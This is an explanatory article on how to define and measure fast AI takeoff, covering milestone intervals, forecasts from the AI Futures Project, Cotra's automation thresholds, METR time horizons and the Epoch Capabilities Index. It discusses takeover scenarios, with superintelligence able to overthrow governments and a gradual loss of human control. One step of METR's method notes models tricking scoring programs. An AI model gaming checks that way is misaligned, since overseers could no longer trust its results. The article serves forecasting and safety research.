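# How to define fast AI takeoff and combine measures that disagree

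## What a definition of fast takeoff has to capture

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of limited influence to AI far beyond human ability, together with its effects on the world. Forecasters argue over whether it will be fast or slow because the speed determines how long people will have to notice, understand and respond to what is happening. If ten years separate useful AI from AI that people cannot keep up with, a government can watch early systems go wrong, write rules and then fix those rules, but if the gap is ten weeks, it will have to rely mostly on what it prepared beforehand. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should work on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on the capacity to steer governments and companies.

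In September 2026 a group that included the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic published a white paper on the short end of that range. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports their warning that AI able to automate its own development could fit a year's advances into weeks. The group called this "intelligence explosion" far from certain and listed computing limits and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it.

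The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky quotes this passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and argues that it leaves open the return on reinvestment, which is how much extra ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. With low returns the process stalls, with moderate returns it resembles ordinary economic growth, and only with high returns does it explode. Good's argument also doesn't specify how long each round of improvement takes, which could be a decade or an afternoon.

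*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that gap in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that AI could improve itself very quickly, a scenario nicknamed "foom". Hanson replied with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had a similar plan to build better tools by using its own. The team pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that the key factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its next input, and that Engelbart's loop was too weak.

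By Yudkowsky's account, even Hanson, the gradualist in this debate, expected machine intelligence to shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. But he doubted that one small team would leave everyone else behind.

### Duration, break and concentration

People have used "fast" to describe at least three properties of a takeoff: its duration in calendar time, a break from the earlier trend, and concentration, meaning that one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world.

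Measuring duration requires only two dates. For breaks, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a usable measure. It extrapolates past progress and expresses any jump above the trend line as the number of years the jump would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score has risen by 5 points a year and a new system gains 40 points at once, the jump is worth eight years of progress. The result depends on which quantity one plots. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200 completely changes society. A graph of its IQ would show nothing unusual, while a graph of its social effects would show a sudden jump.

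People's takeoff scenarios combine these properties in different ways. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page, tabulates several scenarios. Yudkowsky's has a sudden lead and a single dominant project. The scenario of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has an intelligence explosion but neither of these features. A third entry, for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, has one project far ahead without any sudden jump, though the page's compiler notes that this entry combines several scenarios. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, and attributes some of the confusion about AI risk to treating the two as the same.

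### How "slow" came to mean "continuous"

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens with a dispute among futurists. Some expect a breakthrough within a small group, which they call "fast takeoff", while others expect a continuous acceleration spread more widely. This contrast combines whether progress is discontinuous with whether it is concentrated, and doesn't specify how long takeoff lasts. Christiano argued for the continuous version, which became known as "slow", and proposed an economic test for it. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

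A slow takeoff in this sense can arrive sooner than a sharp one. If progress is smooth, developers use moderately capable AI to help build the next generation, and the gains build on one another for years. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Christiano concluded that if takeoff is slow, AI changes the world more and starts to do so earlier. In an exchange published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He said that people with slow-takeoff views usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. The effects come earlier only relative to the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that moment is itself in dispute. Both claims can be true because the two men count from different starting points.

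A "slow" takeoff can still happen soon. Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now gives a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, which readers who took "slow" at face value would not have expected. Even insiders have to guess what others mean by the term. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow takeoff", and supposes that he probably means slow and continuous.

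Some writers prefer "smooth" and "sharp". Those words are better, but they still don't specify how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the computing power used to train the largest models triples every year, and training a vastly superhuman system takes three times as much as training the first system that transforms the economy. The two systems would then be one year apart, with no sharp change in any trend.

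When people argued for fast or slow takeoff, Barnett asked them to make the terms operational, and they often turned out to mean something quite different from what he had thought. His *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects about a dozen definitions, which can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond it in two years, several companies stay level with one another throughout, and world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. An official with two years to respond would surely call this takeoff fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's time bands make it "moderate", Christiano's test makes it slow, and Hanson would count it in his favor because no project pulled far ahead of the others.

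Barnett's catalogue is good evidence that many disputants were answering different questions, but part of the dispute is factual. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether AI somewhat weaker than superintelligence would already transform the world. The size of a disagreement is easier to judge when both sides answer the same question. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil about whether, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will yield AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference.

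### The five parts of an operational definition

An operational definition of takeoff speed needs a quantity to measure, a start, an end or threshold, a baseline period (the earlier stretch of time against which to judge an acceleration), and a source whose figures settle the matter. "Takeoff will be fast" has none of these. Here is one way to supply them, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks:

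> Within the two years from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, there will be a twelve-month period in which the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score of any publicly released model rises by at least three times its average yearly rise over 2024 and 2025. The scores used are those Epoch AI shows on 31 January 2029.

The claim is now that the top public score on Epoch AI's page will rise at least three times as fast from January 2027 through December 2028 as it did in 2024 and 2025. This is much narrower than the original claim, and unlike the original, it can be shown to be wrong.

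Small changes to the parts of the definition can change whether takeoff counts as fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top score rose by 8 points a year in 2024 and 2025 and by 16 points in 2026, and then rises by 24 points in 2027. The 2027 rise is three times the 2024–2025 rate, which counts as fast takeoff, but only 1.5 times the 2026 rate, which does not. The word "publicly" matters too, because a company could use a much stronger model internally all year without changing the score. The source also needs a date, because the makers of an index can revise old scores when they add new tests.

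The end point causes the most trouble in practice. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists end points people may have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including a system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. The point of no return is the right end point for measuring how long people have to respond, but nobody can read it off a chart, and Mowshowitz expects that the loss of control would probably be gradual.

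### Growth shapes and doubling times

The example above compares yearly rises in points, which suits a quantity that normally grows linearly, by the same amount each year. If a quantity normally grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor each year, ever larger yearly rises are a continuation of the old trend. A forecaster therefore has to know how a quantity normally grows before calling a larger rise an acceleration. In exponential growth, the doubling time, which is the time the quantity takes to double, stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, it shrinks.

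| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every 12 months | Faster than exponential: one doubling in year 1, two in year 2, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |

After one year the columns are identical, so someone with only that year's data could not tell them apart. By year four the last column is about 200 times the linear one, and its doubling time has fallen from 12 months to 6, then 4, then 3. A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/*d*), so a doubling time of 6 months means growing 4-fold a year, and 4 months means 8-fold.

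*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) further divides faster-than-exponential growth by whether it reaches infinity at a finite date. A common model sets the rate of improvement equal to *kA*^*r*, where *A* is AI capability and *k* and *r* are constants. Growth is linear when *r* = 0 and exponential when *r* = 1, and it reaches infinity at a finite date when *r* is above 1. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this literally. Something outside the model must start to determine growth before that date. Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, as in the last column of the table.

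The shape of a growth curve does not determine its speed. Yudkowsky describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes, by which time it had doubled 14 times and grown about 16,000-fold. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the pile had sustained the same growth per generation without those delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Both curves are smooth exponentials, but only the slower one leaves time to push a control rod back in. Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, but it shows that calling a takeoff "continuous" does not tell us how much warning time there would be.

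### Proxies, and four families of definition

Nobody can directly measure how much time people will have to respond, so every workable definition uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest. Benchmark scores stand in for capability, and world output stands in for effects on society. A proxy fails when it stops tracking what it stands in for. If regulators kept capable self-driving cars off the roads, for instance, output would stay flat while AI advanced. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges existing benchmarks and other evidence insufficient for measuring progress in automating AI research. It adds that new data may not resolve experts' disagreements, because they start from different assumptions about how that research works.

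A set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separates the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which its impact on the world grows. Three of the four main families of definition belong to the capability side:

- A milestone interval is the calendar time between two stated levels of capability, such as human level and superintelligence.
- A capability growth rate is the speed at which a score or other measure of ability rises, often given as a doubling time.
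- Research pace is how fast AI improves compared with an earlier period, and it tracks the feedback loop that Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* examines, in which AI systems take over the work of building better ones.
- Growth in the outside world covers economic output, as in Christiano's test, and the rate of progress in physical technology, which Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes as a yardstick.

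Only the milestone interval directly measures how long people would have to act. To estimate that time from a doubling time, a research pace or a growth rate, a forecaster must also specify how much AI has to improve before people can no longer keep up.

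## Timing the gap between two capability milestones

To build a milestone interval, a forecaster has to describe two levels of AI capability and state how people will know when AI has reached each one. Most of the disagreement comes from the wording of these descriptions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. The two events sound almost the same, yet the medians are 69 years apart. This problem can affect both endpoints of a milestone interval.

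### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These bands are rough. A takeoff of three weeks falls between fast and moderate, and the moderate band includes both three months and nine years, which would give a government very different amounts of time to respond.

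Both endpoints are hard to observe. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so a system that matches professionals at the last few tasks will probably be far ahead of them at many others. There may be no particular day on which AI becomes human-level. People could argue for months or years about whether it has, so a takeoff that lasts only weeks could end before they agree that it has begun.

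Superintelligence is hard to define as the later milestone. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, notes that it is hard to say how far beyond people a superintelligence must be without naming things it should achieve in the real world. But if the definition requires a real-world feat, such as building a new kind of factory, the measured gap also includes the time needed to run experiments and make equipment.

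### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

In a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. Bostrom's interval starts roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson thought the bigger disagreement was about the period before human-level AI, when systems are weaker than people overall but already have huge effects. His best guess for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence was less than a year.

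"Could readily" sets two conditions. It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and change their workflows, and they must be able to finish within a year if they make it a priority. This excludes a demonstration that costs more than the wages it would save, and a system that a hospital could use only after five years of rebuilding its records. Adoption isn't required, so if insurers could profitably automate claims handling in ten months but choose not to, that work still counts towards the 20%.

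Automating a task also requires more than performing it, because there must be enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the work. Suppose an AI translates as well as a professional, but the world has only enough chips to run a thousand copies. That AI can perform the task but not automate it.

Davidson weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Cognitive" covers anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so it includes a plumber working out where a leak is. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so Davidson valued the first 20% at roughly $10 trillion a year. Fixing the weights keeps the measure from changing when prices do. If AI makes translation almost free, people will spend less on it, but its weight will stay the same. The drawback is that work invented after 2020 has no weight.

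He called the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. His own probabilities in 2023, assuming that full automation happens by 2100, were:

| Probability that the interval is no longer than the figure shown | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI software and hardware research |
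|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

Both columns describe the same expected future. The second has longer intervals because Davidson thought AI research might be much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive work, it might already be able to do most research tasks, so the intervals based on research would have started earlier.

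These figures came from a growth model, which Davidson adjusted by eye, and he described his probabilities as "still massively in flux". He also expected the share of tasks to be hard to measure in practice. The forecast is still difficult to grade because nobody can look up whether or when AI passed 20%.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, uses a ladder of five milestones. It defined them in December 2025 as follows:

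| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can do all of an AI project's coding work, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Can fully automate AI research and development, with research taste equal to the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Leads the project's top human researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher |
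| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equals or beats the top human experts at almost every cognitive task |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

"Research taste" means skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.

To meet the test for AC, the AIs must be as productive on their own, using 5% of the project's computing power, as the human coders would be without any AI. This is less demanding than "replacing its entire coding staff" suggests, because people and AIs working together could still do better than either group alone.

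The two "superintelligent" milestones need a scale that measures how far apart two levels of ability are. If the median professional scores 100 on such a scale and the best humans score 130, an ASI has to score 190. Chess ratings could be used this way, but nobody has a comparable scale for running a company or drafting a law.

In December 2025, forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that the gap from AC to ASI would be under one year and a 60% chance that it would be under three. His model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised the figures mainly because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of the first milestone.

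The group has published new dates for that first milestone several times since then:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives the previous medians slightly differently, as late 2029 and early 2032. Much of the change came from measurements of AI time horizons by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a stated success rate. Kokotajlo now thought this horizon was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had said before. He also lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. With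 a constant doubling time of 4 months, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, although the definition of AC stayed the same.

In April, the median forecasts for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. This suggests that the forecasters changed their views on when takeoff would start far more than on how long it would last. Shorter AI timelines therefore do not mean that anyone expects a faster takeoff.

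By August the group had a second way to date the AC. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every 5 months, and that an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Because the gain grows so quickly, even a large error in the threshold changes the date little. Raising the threshold to 32-fold, as the full model does in its median case, delays the date by less than four months.

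The August forecasts assumed that developers would go as fast as technically feasible, and their ranges were very wide. Lifland's 10th percentile for AC was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070. The first milestone was now expected sooner, but the group also changed its model so that developers have to train a new system before they benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

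The November update focused mainly on SAR, a later milestone than AC. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%. Because SAR comes later than AC, comparing the November forecast for SAR with the August medians for AC would understate how much the group had moved.

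In the same update, the forecasters give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. SAR had not arrived by 10 November 2026, and an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should not arrive before one that can automate AI research. So if TED-AI arrives before 2028, it will follow SAR by less than 14 months. The forecast therefore implies at least a 35–65% chance of a gap that short, although the update does not present the figure as a forecast of takeoff speed.

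A simpler method is to take a detailed scenario and stretch its timeline. *AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, shows AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the transition would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their later estimate of 75% would make it 16 months. The method assumes that the intelligence explosion will lag the scenario by the same factor as progress in 2025 did, which may not be true.

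### Removing the humans

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines milestones by how much output would fall if people stopped working. In farming, the answer today is 100%. Tractors and harvesters have made farms enormously more productive, but if every farmer stopped work, the machines would sit idle. Cotra names three thresholds that a sector could cross:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines can produce anything at all without people, however slowly.
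- Parity is the first point at which removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would increase output, as it would in chess for anyone trying to win as many games as possible per dollar.

Here is how a research laboratory might pass through them, using invented figures in which people and AIs together produce 100 units:

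| Stage | Output without the people | Output without the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 80 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 60 |
| Parity | 40 | 39 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 |

The two losses need not add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. At parity in this example, losing either group causes a loss of about 60 units.

Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production includes the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She expects these two sectors to set the pace for the rest of the economy.

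In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If people stopped working, she expected the AI agents to get stuck and progress to halt within weeks. But she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy, and she expected it to get there within a couple of years. She thought parity might take another couple of years. If each "couple" means two years, changing the milestone from adequacy to parity doubles the forecast from two years to four. Cotra's main warning is that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, the choice of definition can easily double or triple the median.

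She had earlier called AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. In the invented laboratory, that means output above 75 without people, which is well past parity but short of supremacy.

The same thresholds help explain the AI Futures ladder. The AC test compares AIs alone with people alone, so it is a test of parity in coding. By November 2026 the group was describing SAR as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. This is stricter than Cotra's parity for AI research, which compares the AIs with the people who work at the company. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could therefore give different dates for "automated AI research" if one means SAR and the other means Cotra's parity.

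Adequacy is also hard to observe. No company would hand its research to AIs that could only just manage it, so the first systems to reach adequacy will probably never demonstrate it. Parity is easier to estimate through experiments. A company could give the same projects to a human team without AI and to AIs working alone, although a month-long trial would miss problems that take a year to appear.

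### Questions on forecasting platforms

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asks users of the forecasting platform Metaculus to predict the time from the first weak artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the first superintelligent AI. The combined median of their predictions was 42.2 months in November 2024 (283 forecasters), 29.9 months in July 2025, and 32.6 months in late October 2025 (332 forecasters). In July 2025, the middle half of the distribution ran from about 8 months to 10 years.

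Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, starts from the same kind of milestone but ends at a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. Its median in late October 2025 was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter than the other question's. Part of the difference is probably because the other question requires physical abilities. That question's superintelligence has to match the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, including professional sports and preparing food, though it may design robots to do so. All these values predate the 2026 forecasts, so they are better evidence of how changing the end milestone affects the median than of what forecasters think now.

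Questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have looser endpoints. One question is whether six months or fewer will pass between "AGI" and "superintelligence", but neither term is defined. The period starts when a monthly poll first has more people saying that AGI exists than denying it, and ends when a similar poll gives the same result for superintelligence. The question can be resolved this way, but it measures the time between two shifts in opinion. When it opened, about a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed.

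*When will a fast take-off scenario occur*, also on Manifold, requires superintelligence and major disruption within six months of the first AGI. In March 2025, its prices implied a 42% chance of this happening before 2030 and a 76% chance of "After 2030 / Never". These outcomes exclude each other, but traders had left their probabilities adding up to 118%, so neither number is strong evidence.

### Checking a milestone interval

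An easy start line makes the interval longer. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2032, while another expects AGI in 2031 and superintelligence in 2032. Their takeoff estimates, five years and one year, may differ only because they mean different things by AGI. Planned Obsolescence suggests that this probably happens often, because people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version in mind. The Metaculus start line, "weak AGI", has a similar problem. It requires a system to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and three narrower tests. A system could pass all four and still be unable to do most jobs. A forecaster can check for this by moving the start line to a harder milestone and seeing how much of the interval remains.

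Nobody can settle the forecast "superintelligence within two years of AGI" if superintelligence is undefined, because both sides can claim they were right. A usable version specifies the tasks, the human opponents and the judges, and how the forecast will be resolved if nobody runs the tests. This version will be narrower than the original idea, so the forecaster should also state which kinds of superintelligence it would miss.

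The third check concerns arithmetic. People often take one forecast for the start line and another for the finish line and subtract the medians, but the result is generally not the median gap. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| | Start line | Finish line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2031 | 4 years |
| Future B | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |
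| Median | 2029 | 2031 | 1 year |

Subtracting the median start date from the median finish date gives two years, but the median gap is one year. The median start date comes from future B and the median finish date from future A, so the two dates don't occur together in any future the forecaster considered.

The difference between two average dates equals the average gap. Here the average dates are 2030 and 2032, and the average gap is two years. But a few very late dates can dominate an average, and a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no average date.

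The size of the error depends on how the start date and the gap are related, which is disputed. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, early starts tend to come with fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo wondered whether late starts might lead to the fastest takeoffs, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. Forecasters can avoid the error by estimating the gap directly, as in the Metaculus questions, or by simulating many futures and taking the median of the gaps.

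## Measuring how fast capabilities grow

Forecasters can estimate a growth rate from the scores of existing models alone. They can do this much sooner than they can measure a milestone interval, which requires AI to have passed both milestones. The two measures that get most of the attention are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the measure. AI agents often had the skills for each step of a job but failed to string many steps together, and the time a human expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed at it. METR turns that relationship into a number as follows:

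1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.
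3. Each AI model attempts each task six times on its own. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
5. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on an axis where each doubling takes up the same distance, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

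Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the first four steps don't use release dates. METR therefore found the exponential trend rather than assuming it.

The curve in step 4 has the form log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, *α* depends on how able the model is, and *β* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds at half of its attempts on two-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length halves its odds:

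| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks that are very short.

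A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The AI is also more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than others, even though its overall chance is about even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, so two hours is what a new hire would need. Someone who knows the code might need much less.

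### The reported doubling times

METR has published three headline figures for how fast the 50% horizon grows:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | about 7-fold |
| November 2026, with new and longer tasks | 3.6 months | about 10-fold |

The last figure comes from an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

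The rows in the table differ in more than their date, so they can't be read simply as a steady acceleration. One difference is the period they cover. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the 228-task suite, gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day doubling time means 17-fold growth a year, which is faster than the November figure. Comparing two doubling times can mislead if their trend lines start in different years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mixes up two doubling times, attributing one of four months to METR's original plot, which showed seven.

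The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its earlier suite of 170 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. This raised the estimated growth from 4.6-fold to about 7-fold a year. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

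METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is just inside that range, so the two figures alone do not show that growth sped up during 2026.

The slope of the trend line is still much more reliable than its height. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people typically differ. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.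 METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the slope, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark measures only a narrow range of ability. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, so it can distinguish only the models in between. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* covers a wider range by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It uses a method from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, to jointly estimate how able the models are and how hard the benchmarks are.

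The model's expected score is *σ*(*s*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *s* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model two units above scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%.

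Here is how that links models that never took the same test, with invented scores:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

The middle model is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three units harder than the easy one. The old model is one unit above the easy benchmark, and the new model is one unit above the hard one. The new model is therefore three units ahead of the old one. Epoch does this with many models and benchmarks at once and looks for the values that best fit all the scores.

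The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Subtracting 100 points from every model's score would raise GPT-5's lead from 15% to 67% without changing anything about the models. It therefore makes no sense to say that the ECI doubles every so many years. A forecaster can only ask how many points it gains per year and whether that rate has changed.

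Nguyen and Fithian describe the trade-off between the two measures. The ECI can include almost any benchmark because it is not tied to an outside unit such as human working time, but this also makes its points harder to interpret. Companies can also build their own versions of the ECI, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses one that Anthropic uses internally.

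### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. Three use straight lines: one line for all models, one line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models, the first of which came out in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other five curves get steeper over time. The most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

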